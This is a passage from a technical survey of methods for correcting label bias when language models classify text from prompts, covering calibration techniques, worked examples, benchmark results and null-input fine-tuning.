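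With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged a macro-F1 of 50.8 on three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language). Macro-F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score for each class, then averages the classes equally. Contextual calibration lowered the average to 48.4, and domain-context calibration raised it to 64.2. Without any examples, contextual calibration lowered the score much more, from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. Fei and colleagues report that domain-context calibration improved GPT-J by an average of 20% across all 24 of their tasks.

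The two methods differ in three ways, and Fei and colleagues tested each separately. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped. Using random English texts of the same length as real inputs helped more. Using words from the task improved results by another large margin, and only this change removed the bias towards "hate".

Keeping informative label words and correcting for their bias seems better than the simpler option of choosing label words with no link to the subject. With "X" and "Y" as labels for the tweets, the vocabulary no longer biased GPT-J toward either label, but the labels also gave it no information about the task. After correction, "neutral" and "hate" worked best.

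### Batch calibration

Null inputs cause a different problem when a task involves two texts. Suppose the model has to judge whether a sentence answers a question. If both slots contain "N/A", the two texts match. This makes the supposedly empty input evidence for one of the labels, and the model leans towards classifying the texts as belonging together. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found this problem with Google's PaLM 2, and using jumbled words instead of "N/A" did not solve it.

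Their method uses real inputs instead. It averages the model's output over a batch of $M$ unlabelled texts:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i)$$

The batch can be the same texts that the model has to classify, so there is nothing extra to run. If texts arrive over time, a running average does the job, updated after each small batch:

$$r_{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,r_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,\hat{r}_{n+1}$$

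where $\hat{r}_{n+1}$ is the average for the newest batch. The earliest texts then get a rougher correction than later ones, and the same review could receive a different label on a different day.

Zhou and colleagues describe dividing by the average probability as equivalent to subtracting an average from the log-probabilities, but the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms. For example, if three reviews have positive probabilities of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.3, their average is about 0.70, which gives $c = 0.83$. Averaging their log-odds instead gives $c = 1.71$, because the very confident prediction counts for more. The review with probability 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39, so it is labeled positive with the first value of $c$ and negative with the second. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* subtracts the batch mean of the log-odds.

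A bigger concern is that the batch average reflects both the model's preference and the true mix of labels. If 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive, even an unbiased model will have a high average probability for "positive", and subtracting it pushes positive reviews towards "negative". Batch calibration therefore assumes that the batch is roughly balanced. Calibrating with null inputs avoids this problem but assumes that an uninformative text exists.

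With one example in the prompt, batch calibration had the highest average score across 13 classification tasks on both the small and large versions of PaLM 2. Zhou and colleagues also applied it to image classification and added a variant that uses labelled examples to fit one extra parameter.

### Learning the boundary instead

In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) look at how the model's outputs cluster instead of estimating a neutral reference. If the model can tell good reviews from bad ones, its outputs should form two groups, and the best cut-off lies between them, wherever they fall.

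The method runs the model on a small set of unlabelled texts and records the log-probability of each label. It then fits a mixture of bell curves, one for each class, by alternately assigning texts to curves and refitting the curves. The curves are not yet matched to labels, so the method chooses the pairing with the highest total of average log-probabilities. A new text gets the label of the curve under which its output is most probable. The fitting can settle on a poor solution, so Han and colleagues repeat it from 100 random starting points and keep the fit with the clearest pairing.

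A simplified one-dimensional example shows how this differs from subtracting a reference point. Suppose the log-odds of negative reviews centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of positive reviews centre on 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging the log-odds of a balanced batch gives a cut-off of 2.5, halfway between the centres. The fitted curves cross at about 2.0, because the log-odds of negative reviews vary less. If 90% of the reviews are positive, the batch average rises to 3.7, and using it as the cut-off mislabels about 42% of the positive reviews. The crossing point stays at 2.0 if the fit is accurate, because Han and colleagues ignore the relative sizes of the clusters when they classify.

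The same flexibility also allows an error that can't occur with a single reference point. These two curves cross again at about −0.75, and below that the wider curve is higher again. A review with log-odds of −1 would therefore be labeled positive, even though it looks clearly negative.

Han and colleagues tested their method on nine tasks, using five models with between 0.8 and 176 billion parameters. On average, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than without correction and 6 points higher than with contextual calibration. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-2-XL reached 90.4% on film reviews, against 79.9% with contextual calibration, but Bloom, the largest model, reached only 56.8% at sorting questions by type, against 64.8% with contextual calibration.

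Zhou and colleagues found that the curves failed to capture the classes on a two-text task, and they list tasks with many classes as a weakness of the method. The second criticism looks too broad, because on DBPedia, which has 14 classes, GPT-J with eight examples reached 95.1% with Han and colleagues' method and 90.8% with contextual calibration. With Bloom, however, Han and colleagues' method again fell behind.

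### Prompts whose examples change

Many systems select prompt examples separately for each query, usually by searching for similar solved cases. Since the examples affect the model's label bias, each prompt then needs its own $c$. Contextual calibration can estimate it by running three null inputs with every prompt, but Tan and colleagues calculate that this triples the number of model runs. Using a single batch average requires less computation but ignores the differences between prompts.

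Tan and colleagues' method, Surprise Calibration, estimates $c$ from information that the model produces anyway. A left-to-right model that reads a solved example has a probability for each label just before it reaches the correct one. The surprise of example $j$ is

$$-\log P(y_j \mid e_j, D_{j-1}),$$

where $e_j$ is the example's text, $y_j$ its label and $D_{j-1}$ the examples before it. If the model gave the label a probability of 0.9, its surprise is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.3.

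One experiment tested whether surprise predicts changes in label bias by adding one example at a time to a fixed prompt and re-estimating the model's label preference. On four two-class tasks, among examples with the same label, the more surprising ones shifted the preference further towards that label.

A small recurrent network computes the correction. It processes the examples' surprises in order, each with a sign that shows which label was correct, and outputs an adjustment $a_y$ to add to each label's log-probability, so $c = a_{-} - a_{+}$. The language model stays unchanged, but the small network needs training on queries with known labels, which none of the methods in the table above requires.

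Over eight tasks with three examples per prompt, the new method raised average accuracy from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for the 7B version. Batch calibration reached 76.5% and 78.8%. Linear probe calibration is a fairer comparison because it also learns its correction from labelled data. It reached 76.8% and 79.6%, between one and two points below the new method. Much of the 7B model's gain came from one task, MNLI, where accuracy rose by 14 points. The average gain on the other seven tasks was about two points.

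It is also unclear how much the surprise matters. Tan and colleagues repeated the test with every surprise value set to the same size, which left the network with little more than the sequence of labels in the prompt. For the 3B model, accuracy fell by less than a point on three tasks (film reviews, paraphrases and question answering) and rose by 0.7 points on MNLI. Most of the gain on the paraphrase and question-answering tasks remained, although Tan and colleagues conclude that the size of the surprise plays a crucial role. The network may mainly be learning how the order and balance of labels affect the model.

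### Labels made of several words

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of these methods assume that each label is a single token. Researchers often rename longer labels to fit, or use only the first token of each label. Using only the first token fails for "very positive" and "very negative", which begin with the same token. Renaming is hard for labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", two of a bank's categories for customer messages, because shortening them to one token can lose the distinction between them.

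The alternative is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a label. Each factor is below one, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) calls this label-length bias. For example, if a model gives "Health" a probability of 0.3 and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" probabilities of 0.05, 0.99 and 0.99, the product for "Business & Finance" is 0.049, about a sixth of the probability of "Health".

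The usual fix is the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product for a label of $n$ tokens. Here it is 0.37, and "Business & Finance" now wins, but for a bad reason. The label's second and third tokens are almost certain once the first has appeared, whatever the text is about, and they pull the mean up. Normalized contextual calibration, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's method, removes this advantage by dividing by the geometric mean for the same label on null inputs:

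$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{P(y \mid x_{\text{null}})^{1/n}}$$

In practice they average the denominator over five null inputs.

The paper shows why both steps are needed by adding an absurd sixth label to a sentiment task: the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The text to classify is an ecstatic product review. Llama 3.1 8B's raw probabilities favour "positive", which is one token shorter than the correct "very positive". The geometric mean favours the Dickens passage because the model has memorised it. Dividing the raw products by their null-input values gives the passage 99%, since its reference probability is so tiny that almost any score is large by comparison. This is overshoot, a correction so strong that it reverses the preference, in this case from short labels to long ones. Using the geometric mean and dividing by the null-input values together gives "very positive"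 81%.

The same thing happens on real tasks. With five examples in the prompt, the model's macro-F1 on 77 types of banking query was 37.8 with raw probabilities, 36.3 with the geometric mean, 0.1 with division alone and 59.5 with both. The 0.1 comes from an extension of Zhao and colleagues' method that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense built for comparison, so it should not count against the original method, which used only first tokens.

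Averaged over eight tasks, the score rose from 54.2 to 63.5. With length normalization, random in-domain words and batch averages worked slightly better as reference points than null inputs, scoring 65.6 and 65.9. Without normalization, the same two methods scored 17.7 and 22.2. For long labels, length normalization therefore matters far more than the choice of reference point.

The method can lower scores on tasks with few labels. When the labels were four news topics, the score fell from 83.8 to 78.0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this happened because five examples had already shown the model every label, leaving little bias to correct. The method also needs the probability of every token in every label, but some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

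### Why free-form answers fall outside

All these corrections compare candidates on a list, though the list can differ from question to question, as it does in Holtzman and colleagues' tests. A summary or an essay has no list of candidates, and the neutral target no longer makes sense. "Positive" and "negative" should be equally probable when there is no review, but gibberish should not be as probable as a sentence. Searching all possible text for the highest ratio of $P(y \mid x)$ to $P(y \mid x_{\text{null}})$ would favour strings that are extremely unlikely under $x_{\text{null}}$. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the related point that fluent sentences are fairly probable under any input, so the correction would penalize fluency.

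Short answers are a borderline case. For prompts such as "Obama was born in", Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of the answer, treating the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens as the list of labels. Once the first token was chosen, the rest of the answer was usually almost certain. The correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on such facts from 23.5% to 30.1% without examples, but did not raise it with four examples. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapts the PMI score to a system that writes updates to a record of a conversation. The system generates text, but only certain updates are valid, so the answers are still far from open-ended.

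Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, avoid the need for a list by changing the input. They adjust the embeddings, the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the answers in the prompt's own examples. The model's weights stay fixed. This raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy from 71% to 84% on a format-copying task, but it did not change accuracy on string completion for any of the three models tested. Because the method estimates no reference point, it works for free-form answers, but a gain in accuracy is not evidence that it has reduced label bias.

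## When an output correction works and when it fails

An output correction can raise accuracy only if its reference point matches the model's label bias on the texts being classified and the model's log-odds separate the classes once that bias is removed. Several studies from 2026 tested corrections on enough models and datasets to show that either condition can fail.

### A reference point from balanced questions

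Bhatt and Ivanova's method, RBCorr, estimates a model's bias from about 100 questions with known answers, chosen so that each option is correct equally often. It averages the model's log-probability for each option over these questions, then subtracts that average from the option's log-probability on every other question. Unlike batch calibration, RBCorr does not depend on the mix of classes in a batch, but it needs labelled questions. Using 500 or 1,000 of them raised accuracy only slightly more than using 100.

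The tests covered 12 open models and three kinds of task: four sets of yes-no questions, two sets about whether one sentence follows from another, and four groups of four-option exam questions. The table shows accuracy and total variation distance (TVD, the gap between predicted and true label shares) for Llama3.1-8B with two examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
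|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (reading, 2 options) | 59.0%, 0.410 | 70.8%, 0.287 | 85.5%, 0.103 | 87.9%, 0.009 |
| EWoK (everyday knowledge, 2 options) | 65.9%, 0.305 | 72.5%, 0.025 | 71.9%, 0.084 | 72.5%, 0.018 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs, 3 options) | 49.0%, 0.333 | 60.7%, 0.304 | 53.3%, 0.190 | 54.4%, 0.111 |
| Social science (exams, 4 options) | 69.7%, 0.038 | 55.7%, 0.386 | 69.7%, 0.075 | 69.4%, 0.078 |

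RBCorr raised the model's score on bAbI by 28.9 points. Before correction, its instruction-tuned version was 27.6 points ahead. After both were corrected, the gap was 0.8 points, so nearly all of the tuned version's apparent advantage in reading came from weaker label bias.

The gain on EWoK was much smaller, although RBCorr removed almost all of the bias there too. On a balanced yes-no test, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − TVD, because a model must be wrong at least as often as it overuses one answer. Before correction, this ceiling was 59.0% on bAbI, exactly what the model scored, and 69.5% on EWoK. RBCorr raised both ceilings to about 98% or higher, but the model reached only 72.5% on EWoK. A general preference for "No" does not explain most of its remaining errors there.

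A correction can also raise accuracy without making the answers much more balanced. On SNLI, contextual calibration gave the largest gain in accuracy, but the answers were still spread across the labels almost as unevenly as before.

On the four-option questions, contextual calibration lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points in all four subject groups and made its answers much more skewed. The model had been close to balanced on social science, so there was little to correct. A plausible reason for the harm is that the letters A to D mean nothing when the question is "N/A", so the model's preference among them poorly predicts its preference among real options, though Bhatt and Ivanova did not test this. Batch calibration and RBCorr changed accuracy on these questions by at most 0.7 points.

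### Reusing a reference point elsewhere

RBCorr's correction is a list of numbers, one for each option, so it is easy to compute in one setting and apply in another. Bhatt and Ivanova tested such transfers by changing the dataset, the model or the prompt format, one at a time. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction of a correction computed for the new setting.

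| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy | Average change in TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points | −0.025 |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points | +0.030 |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points | +0.014 |

These conditions were favourable, since the datasets always shared a question type and the models always belonged to the same family. However, the 80% rule is strict. If a setting's own correction gains 0.5 points of accuracy, a borrowed one that gains 0.3 points counts as a failure. The averages avoid this problem but are not much more encouraging. Corrections borrowed from another model or prompt format did not improve accuracy on average and left the answers slightly more skewed.

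A correction could also work from one setting to another but fail in the opposite direction, because an error of the same size changes more answers in some settings than in others. If the right reference points are 1 and 3, swapping them puts each setting off by 2. That error changes many answers where the log-odds cluster near the cut-off, but few where they are widely spread.

Some corrections may transfer better. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) examined how irrelevant text in a prompt changes the gap between two answers' scores in LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. It modelled the change with a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, then reversed it:

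$$m_{\text{cal}} = \frac{m_c - b}{a}$$

Here $m_c$ is the gap with the irrelevant text present. Values of $a$ and $b$ fitted on one dataset partly restored the model's original decisions on others. But this correction undoes the effect of the irrelevant text, and the experiment used only one model, so the result does not show that label preferences transfer.

### Models that give every text the same label

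In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan tested corrections on cases of label collapse, their term for extreme label bias in which a model gives every text the same label. They used three diffusion models and two left-to-right models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews or safety-related statements using 20 pairs of label words, many unrelated to the task, such as "circle" and "square".

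The main comparison used eight examples per prompt and covered 86 combinations of model and word pair. Of these, 45 had collapsed, meaning that the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time and its accuracy was near chance. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 and broke two of the other 41. Domain-context calibration also repaired 16. A version of PMI repaired four and broke five. This is weak evidence against the method of Holtzman and colleagues, because the version tested divided by the label probabilities for the same text without examples, whereas they divide by the probability after a short stock phrase.

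Batch calibration brought the answers back to balance in all 45 cases but restored accuracy in only 36. The perfect score for balance is less impressive than it looks. Subtracting the mean from any roughly symmetric set of numbers leaves about half of them above zero, whether or not the numbers have anything to do with the texts. Two imaginary models with the same mean log-odds show the difference:

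| Model | Log-odds of two positive reviews | Log-odds of two negative reviews | Correct before | Correct after subtracting 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5, 6.3 | 5.7, 5.5 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 6.1, 5.9 | 6.1, 5.9 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both models label every review positive before correction and half of them positive afterwards. Model A's scores already separated positive from negative reviews before correction, while model B's did not. The nine cases in which accuracy did not recover resemble model B, because Guo and Yuan found no information about the text in the centred log-odds. Correction can therefore balance a model's answers while leaving them no more accurate than coin flips.

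No other reference point could fix model B, because subtracting a constant never changes how texts rank. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) proposes a more flexible correction, which multiplies each class's log-odds by a weight learned from labelled data and then adds an offset. With three or more labels, the weights can tilt the boundaries between classes, which offsets alone cannot do. With two labels, a positive weight only moves the cut-off, and a negative one reverses the model's ranking. Neither weight helps if the log-odds are the same for both classes.

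In a follow-up with three new word pairs, batch calibration more often balanced the predictions without restoring accuracy. It rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions but restored accuracy in 207 (69%).

### Which collapses a null input can repair

Contextual calibration fails in a different way: it often subtracts too little. Guo and Yuan measure this with the prior share, the size of the log-odds on null inputs relative to the size of the average log-odds on real texts:

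$$\text{prior share} = \frac{|b|}{|\bar{\ell}|}$$

They computed it for the 38 most severe collapses, in which at least 95% of the answers were the same. A repair here means only that this share fell below 80%.

| Prior share | Repaired by contextual calibration |
|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | 0 of 18 |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | 5 of 15 |
| 0.8 or above | 4 of 5 |

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose real texts have log-odds of 6, give or take 1. If null inputs give 3, the prior share is 0.5, and subtracting 3 leaves every text with log-odds of at least 2, so no answer changes. If null inputs give 5.4, the texts end up between −0.4 and 1.6, and some answers can change. The other part comes from the measurements, in which null inputs often reveal half of the preference or less.

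Contextual calibration could correct the bias from a pair of label words in one model but not in another. Llama-3, with a prior share of 0.95 for "circle", gave that label to every text before calibration and to 49% of texts afterwards. The diffusion model iLLaDA had a lower prior share, 0.61, but still answered "circle" every time after calibration. The correction could also stop working as examples were added to the prompt. With "positive" and "negative" as label words, calibration kept the diffusion model LLaDA near balance with up to 16 examples, but by 24 it was again calling everything positive. By then, the examples were affecting its answers on real texts more than could be measured with null inputs.

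With four news topics instead of two labels, contextual calibration repaired 49 of 894 collapsed conditions, while batch calibration repaired 824. These figures come from a single pass through the model, but diffusion models normally produce an answer over several steps. Applying the contextual correction at each step cleanly repaired only four of 96 conditions, some of which had not collapsed. In one of those healthy conditions, it overcorrected, cutting the share of "safe" answers from 59.5% to 22.5%.

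### When the classes are unequal

Guo and Yuan's two-label test sets were half positive and half negative, which suits batch calibration. On an unbalanced batch, the method can lower accuracy. Suppose a batch contains nine positive reviews with log-odds of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and one negative review with log-odds of −1. With the cut-off at zero, the model classifies all ten correctly. Batch calibration subtracts the mean, 2.4, from each value. The four positive reviews with log-odds of 1 or 2 then fall below zero, and accuracy drops from 10 out of 10 to 6 out of 10.

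| Reference point | Cut-off | Labelled positive | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean log-odds of the batch | 2.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean probability of the batch | 1.63 | 7 | 8 |
| Mean log-odds with both classes weighted equally | 0.89 | 9 | 10 |

Averaging probabilities, as Zhou and colleagues do, gives a lower cut-off and two fewer errors, but it has the same flaw. The last row follows the logic of RBCorr and puts the cut-off at 0.89, midway between the positive reviews' average of 2.78 and the negative review's score of −1. This gives no errors, but finding the cut-off requires knowing which reviews are positive.

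Subtracting 2.4 makes the model give each label five times. The true shares are 90% and 10%, so the TVD from them rises from 0 to 0.4. Anyone who checks only for an even split would mistake this failure for a success.

A method from statistics estimates the class mix instead of assuming that it is even. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, applied it to models that return probabilities for a list of options supplied by the user. The method rescales each prediction:

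$$P'(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the model's average prediction on an earlier set of texts, and $q(y)$ is the estimated share of class $y$ in the new batch. The method starts with $q = \pi$, then repeatedly rescales the predictions and averages them to get a new $q$ until $q$ stops changing. Batch calibration uses the same formula with $\pi$ set to the batch average and $q$ fixed at an even split.

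When Iqbal and colleagues changed the class mix, this method lowered the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no clear effect on three other datasets. The method seems to correct for the changed mix rather than for label bias, because it barely altered Jev's error when the mix stayed the same. A correction fitted on labelled texts did far better. On hate speech, it cut the average error under changed mixes from 0.271 to 0.071, while the method without labels cut it to 0.254.

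### Applied tests in 2026

Iqbal and colleagues also tried contextual calibration on their five datasets, using five models that had not been trained on the tasks. It lowered every model's macro-F1 on financial news and hate speech, by 7.6 to 27.0 points. On the other three datasets, which cover requests to digital assistants and types of question, macro-F1 changed by at most 2.7 points, except for one drop of 9.8 points.

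Contextual calibration caused large losses on the two datasets with the most label bias, where the models' average predictions were furthest from the true class shares. For Jev, part of the problem is that the service rounds probabilities to two decimals and so returns exact zeros, and dividing by a number near zero produces very large corrections. Rounding cannot explain the losses of the four models that ran locally.

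Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested corrections on ordered scales, such as ratings from "very negative" to "very positive". They ran each prompt twice on ten recent commercial and open models, once with 1 as the most negative rating and once with 1 as the most positive, and counted how often the meaning of the answer changed. On film reviews, the meaning changed for 8.5% to 19.5% of answers, depending on the model.

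Without correction, Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, averaged 55.6% accuracy and 12.7% flips over five datasets. Contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised flips by 3.3. PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for answer positions by reordering the options, raised accuracy by 0.9 points and flips by 0.7. The standard deviation of each change is larger than the change itself, so the results do not establish that either correction does harm, but they also give no evidence that either makes the answers more consistent.

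This may be because a correction subtracts the same amount for every text, while a flip depends on how the particular text interacts with the order of the labels. Changing the question worked better. When Wang and colleagues showed the model one reference text for each rating and asked which was closest to the new text, flips fell by 18.1 points on the three datasets with more than two classes, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

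In a third test, on fault diagnosis, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked two models whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly. Half of the extracts did. The researchers called a configuration degenerate if the model answered "anomaly" more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. A degenerate configuration can still get a respectable score. Without examples, Mistral-Small flagged every extract from the cloud platform OpenStack, which gives an F1 of 0.67 at 50% accuracy.

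| Prompt | Degenerate without correction | After contextual calibration | After batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar past cases | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Neither contextual calibration nor batch calibration made much difference overall in Patel and colleagues' study, and contextual calibration made two working configurations degenerate. Batch calibration's small effect is surprising because the test set was balanced and the method had rebalanced every collapsed two-label condition in Guo and Yuan's study. Patel and colleagues do not explain it, but a few extreme outputs may have distorted the average that batch calibration subtracts. If nine extracts have log-odds of 0 and a tenth has −10, the mean is −1, and subtracting it raises the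 nine to 1, so all nine are classified as anomalies.

Adding three similar past cases with their correct labels eliminated degenerate behaviour without any correction. These examples also provide evidence about the case being classified, which no reference point can. The comparison is uneven because this approach needs a store of labelled cases, but it suggests that many of the models' poor answers came from a lack of information as well as from label bias.

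### A bias that changes with the setting

These results suggest that label bias varies with the dataset, so it can't be measured once for a model and subtracted everywhere. In Patel and colleagues' tests, even the direction of the bias varied. Without examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 92% and 86% of the log extracts from two supercomputing systems, but only 11% and 18% of those from a file system and a cloud platform. Its overall rate was 51.8%, almost exactly right. A reference point based on all the extracts together would therefore probably be close to zero and leave the four large biases in place. Llama-3.1-70B was biased in the same direction as Claude on each dataset, so these biases may come more from the logs than from the model.

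The prompt can also reverse the direction of the bias. When the label words were "ancient" and "modern" and the prompt alternated between examples of the two classes, three of Guo and Yuan's five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When the examples were grouped by class, all five mostly answered "modern". A correction computed for the alternating order would push those three models further towards "modern" when the examples are grouped.

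A reference point therefore needs to come from the same model, prompt and kind of text that it will correct. This takes little work for one fixed task, but the work grows with each new combination of model, dataset and prompt format. Bhatt and Ivanova's experiments cover 336 such combinations. One hundred labelled questions per dataset would be enough for all of them, since the labels can be reused, but the models would have to answer 33,600 calibration questions. If a service does not provide probabilities, users can try to estimate the bias by sampling many answers, though Bhatt and Ivanova warn that this may be less precise.

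A small labelled sample is useful even with methods that do not require one. It shows whether the classes are roughly equal in size, as batch calibration assumes, and whether accuracy rises as predictions become more balanced. If accuracy stays near chance at every cut-off, improving it requires a different prompt, better examples or other label words. For instance, only one of the 20 label-word pairs, "strong" and "weak", worked for all five of Guo and Yuan's models.

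Bhatt and Ivanova suggest training a model to produce the corrected probabilities itself, so that nothing has to be subtracted when the model is in use. Their correction terms seldom carried over to new prompts and datasets, and the training would be much more useful if its effect did.

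## Fine-tuning a model on inputs that carry no information

Null-input fine-tuning trains a model to assign equal probability to all the label words when the input text is meaningless. He et al. (2024) introduced the method and tested it mainly on RoBERTa-large, a masked language model with 355 million parameters.

One reason to change the weights rather than correct the outputs is that an output correction may no longer suit the model after further fine-tuning. Many users of small models fine-tune them on a few labelled examples, which usually gives much higher accuracy than in-context learning.

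### Building the training prompts

Contextual calibration averages over three null inputs, and its accuracy depends on which ones are chosen. He et al. wanted a larger and more varied set so that no single odd input could distort the training. They asked GPT-4 for meaningless symbols, words, phrases and sentences, 500 at a time, and deleted duplicates. Three rounds produced 1,000 different inputs. The request didn't mention a task, so the same list can be used for every task.

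A neutral input such as "The film was average" differs from a null input because it gives information about the film. When He and colleagues ran their null inputs and a set of neutral film reviews through a sentiment model, the two formed separate clusters. This does not establish that the null inputs carry no information. One of them is "A message without purpose.", and a reader who had to complete "A message without purpose. The movie was ___" might well choose "bad". Training a model towards equal probabilities on that prompt would push it towards favourable labels for no good reason.

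The next step removes inputs that fit the prompt badly. BERT learned in pretraining to judge whether one sentence follows another, and He and colleagues used this to score how naturally the task's answer format follows each null input. With the answer format "It is about ___.", "This is an example sentence." scored 0.9996 and a row of slashes scored 0.0008. They kept the 800 highest-scoring inputs, because random strings are rare in training text and may produce erratic outputs. Across five tasks, filtering raised average zero-shot accuracy from 48.4% to 49.5%.

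Each prompt consists of an input that carries no information, followed by the task's answer format. For news topics, one prompt is "An empty sentence. It is about ___.", and the label words are "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Technology". Tasks that ask for the attitude towards a particular thing need a different format, such as "Service was ___", because the aim is to correct the model's associations with the word "service". He et al. take these words from the task's own training set and skip the filter. If the real prompts will contain solved examples, the training prompts contain them too.

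### The loss

The training minimizes a loss with two terms. Both use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's label probabilities are from $U$, the even split:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P_i) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, \bar{P})$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's output for null input $i$, $N$ is the number of inputs in the batch, and $\bar{P}$ is the average output over the batch. For $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels,

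$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) = \sum_y \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \log \frac{1/|\mathcal{Y}|}{P(y)}.$$

If a model gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223.$$

The gradient with respect to each label's logit is the label's probability minus its target:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_y} = P(y) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

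In the example, the gradient is +0.3 for the favoured label's logit and −0.3 for the other. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the second. The gradient shrinks as the probabilities approach 0.5 and is zero when they reach it.

The first term is necessary because the average output can be even when the individual outputs are not. The table shows the loss for a batch of two null inputs.

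| Probability of "great" on the two inputs | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.446 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model has a strong preference on each input, but the preferences cancel out in the average. The second term alone would rate this model as perfectly calibrated. A model that is perfectly calibrated by the first term is also perfectly calibrated by the second, because if every output is even, so is their average. The second term puts extra weight on any preference that the inputs share, so it doubles the push in the first row and adds nothing in the second. He and colleagues included it to make training more stable.

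### Training only the offsets

He and colleagues adjust only the offset parameters, the constants inside the layers. In RoBERTa-large, that means changing fewer than about 355,000 numbers. They give three reasons: training takes less compute, the other weights hold knowledge of language that a full update could damage, and earlier research had found that tuning offsets alone can adapt a model well. *BEFT* (2025) continues that line of research, choosing which offsets to train by measuring how far they move during fine-tuning.

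Changing an offset can do more than an output correction, depending on where the offset is. A constant added to the logit of "great" raises it equally for every text, as an output correction would. A constant added in an earlier layer interacts with the text in later layers, so its effect can differ between a good review and a bad one. Null-input fine-tuning could therefore change how a model ranks texts, which subtracting a reference point never does. However, the loss doesn't ensure that this change is an improvement, because it is computed without any real texts.

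### Why training stops after one batch

The same limitation makes long training risky, because a model that gives every label equal probability, whatever the text, also minimizes the loss. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways training might change a model's log-odds of "positive". The loss is the divergence on the null input.

| Model | Null input | Good review | Bad review | Loss |
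|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.39 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.223 |
| Everything lowered by 1.39 | 0 | 1.61 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Everything shrunk to a tenth | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Everything shrunk to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering all the log-odds by the same amount fixes the misclassified bad review. Shrinking them to a tenth nearly eliminates the loss but doesn't fix the error, and shrinking them to zero leaves the model unable to classify anything. This last model has the same loss as the useful one in the second row.

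He and colleagues tracked accuracy during training. It rose sharply during the first batch or first few batches, then fell and became unstable. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, gave less improvement, and a higher one harmed performance. In the zero-shot setting, where no labelled examples are available, they therefore stop after a single batch of 32 null inputs. This updates the offsets only once, so most of the 1,000 inputs that GPT-4 wrote are not used for the zero-shot results.

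With a few labelled examples, the researchers can check the model's accuracy during training and save the most accurate version. They also keep the version from the first batch, because a check on so few examples can easily miss the best point to stop.

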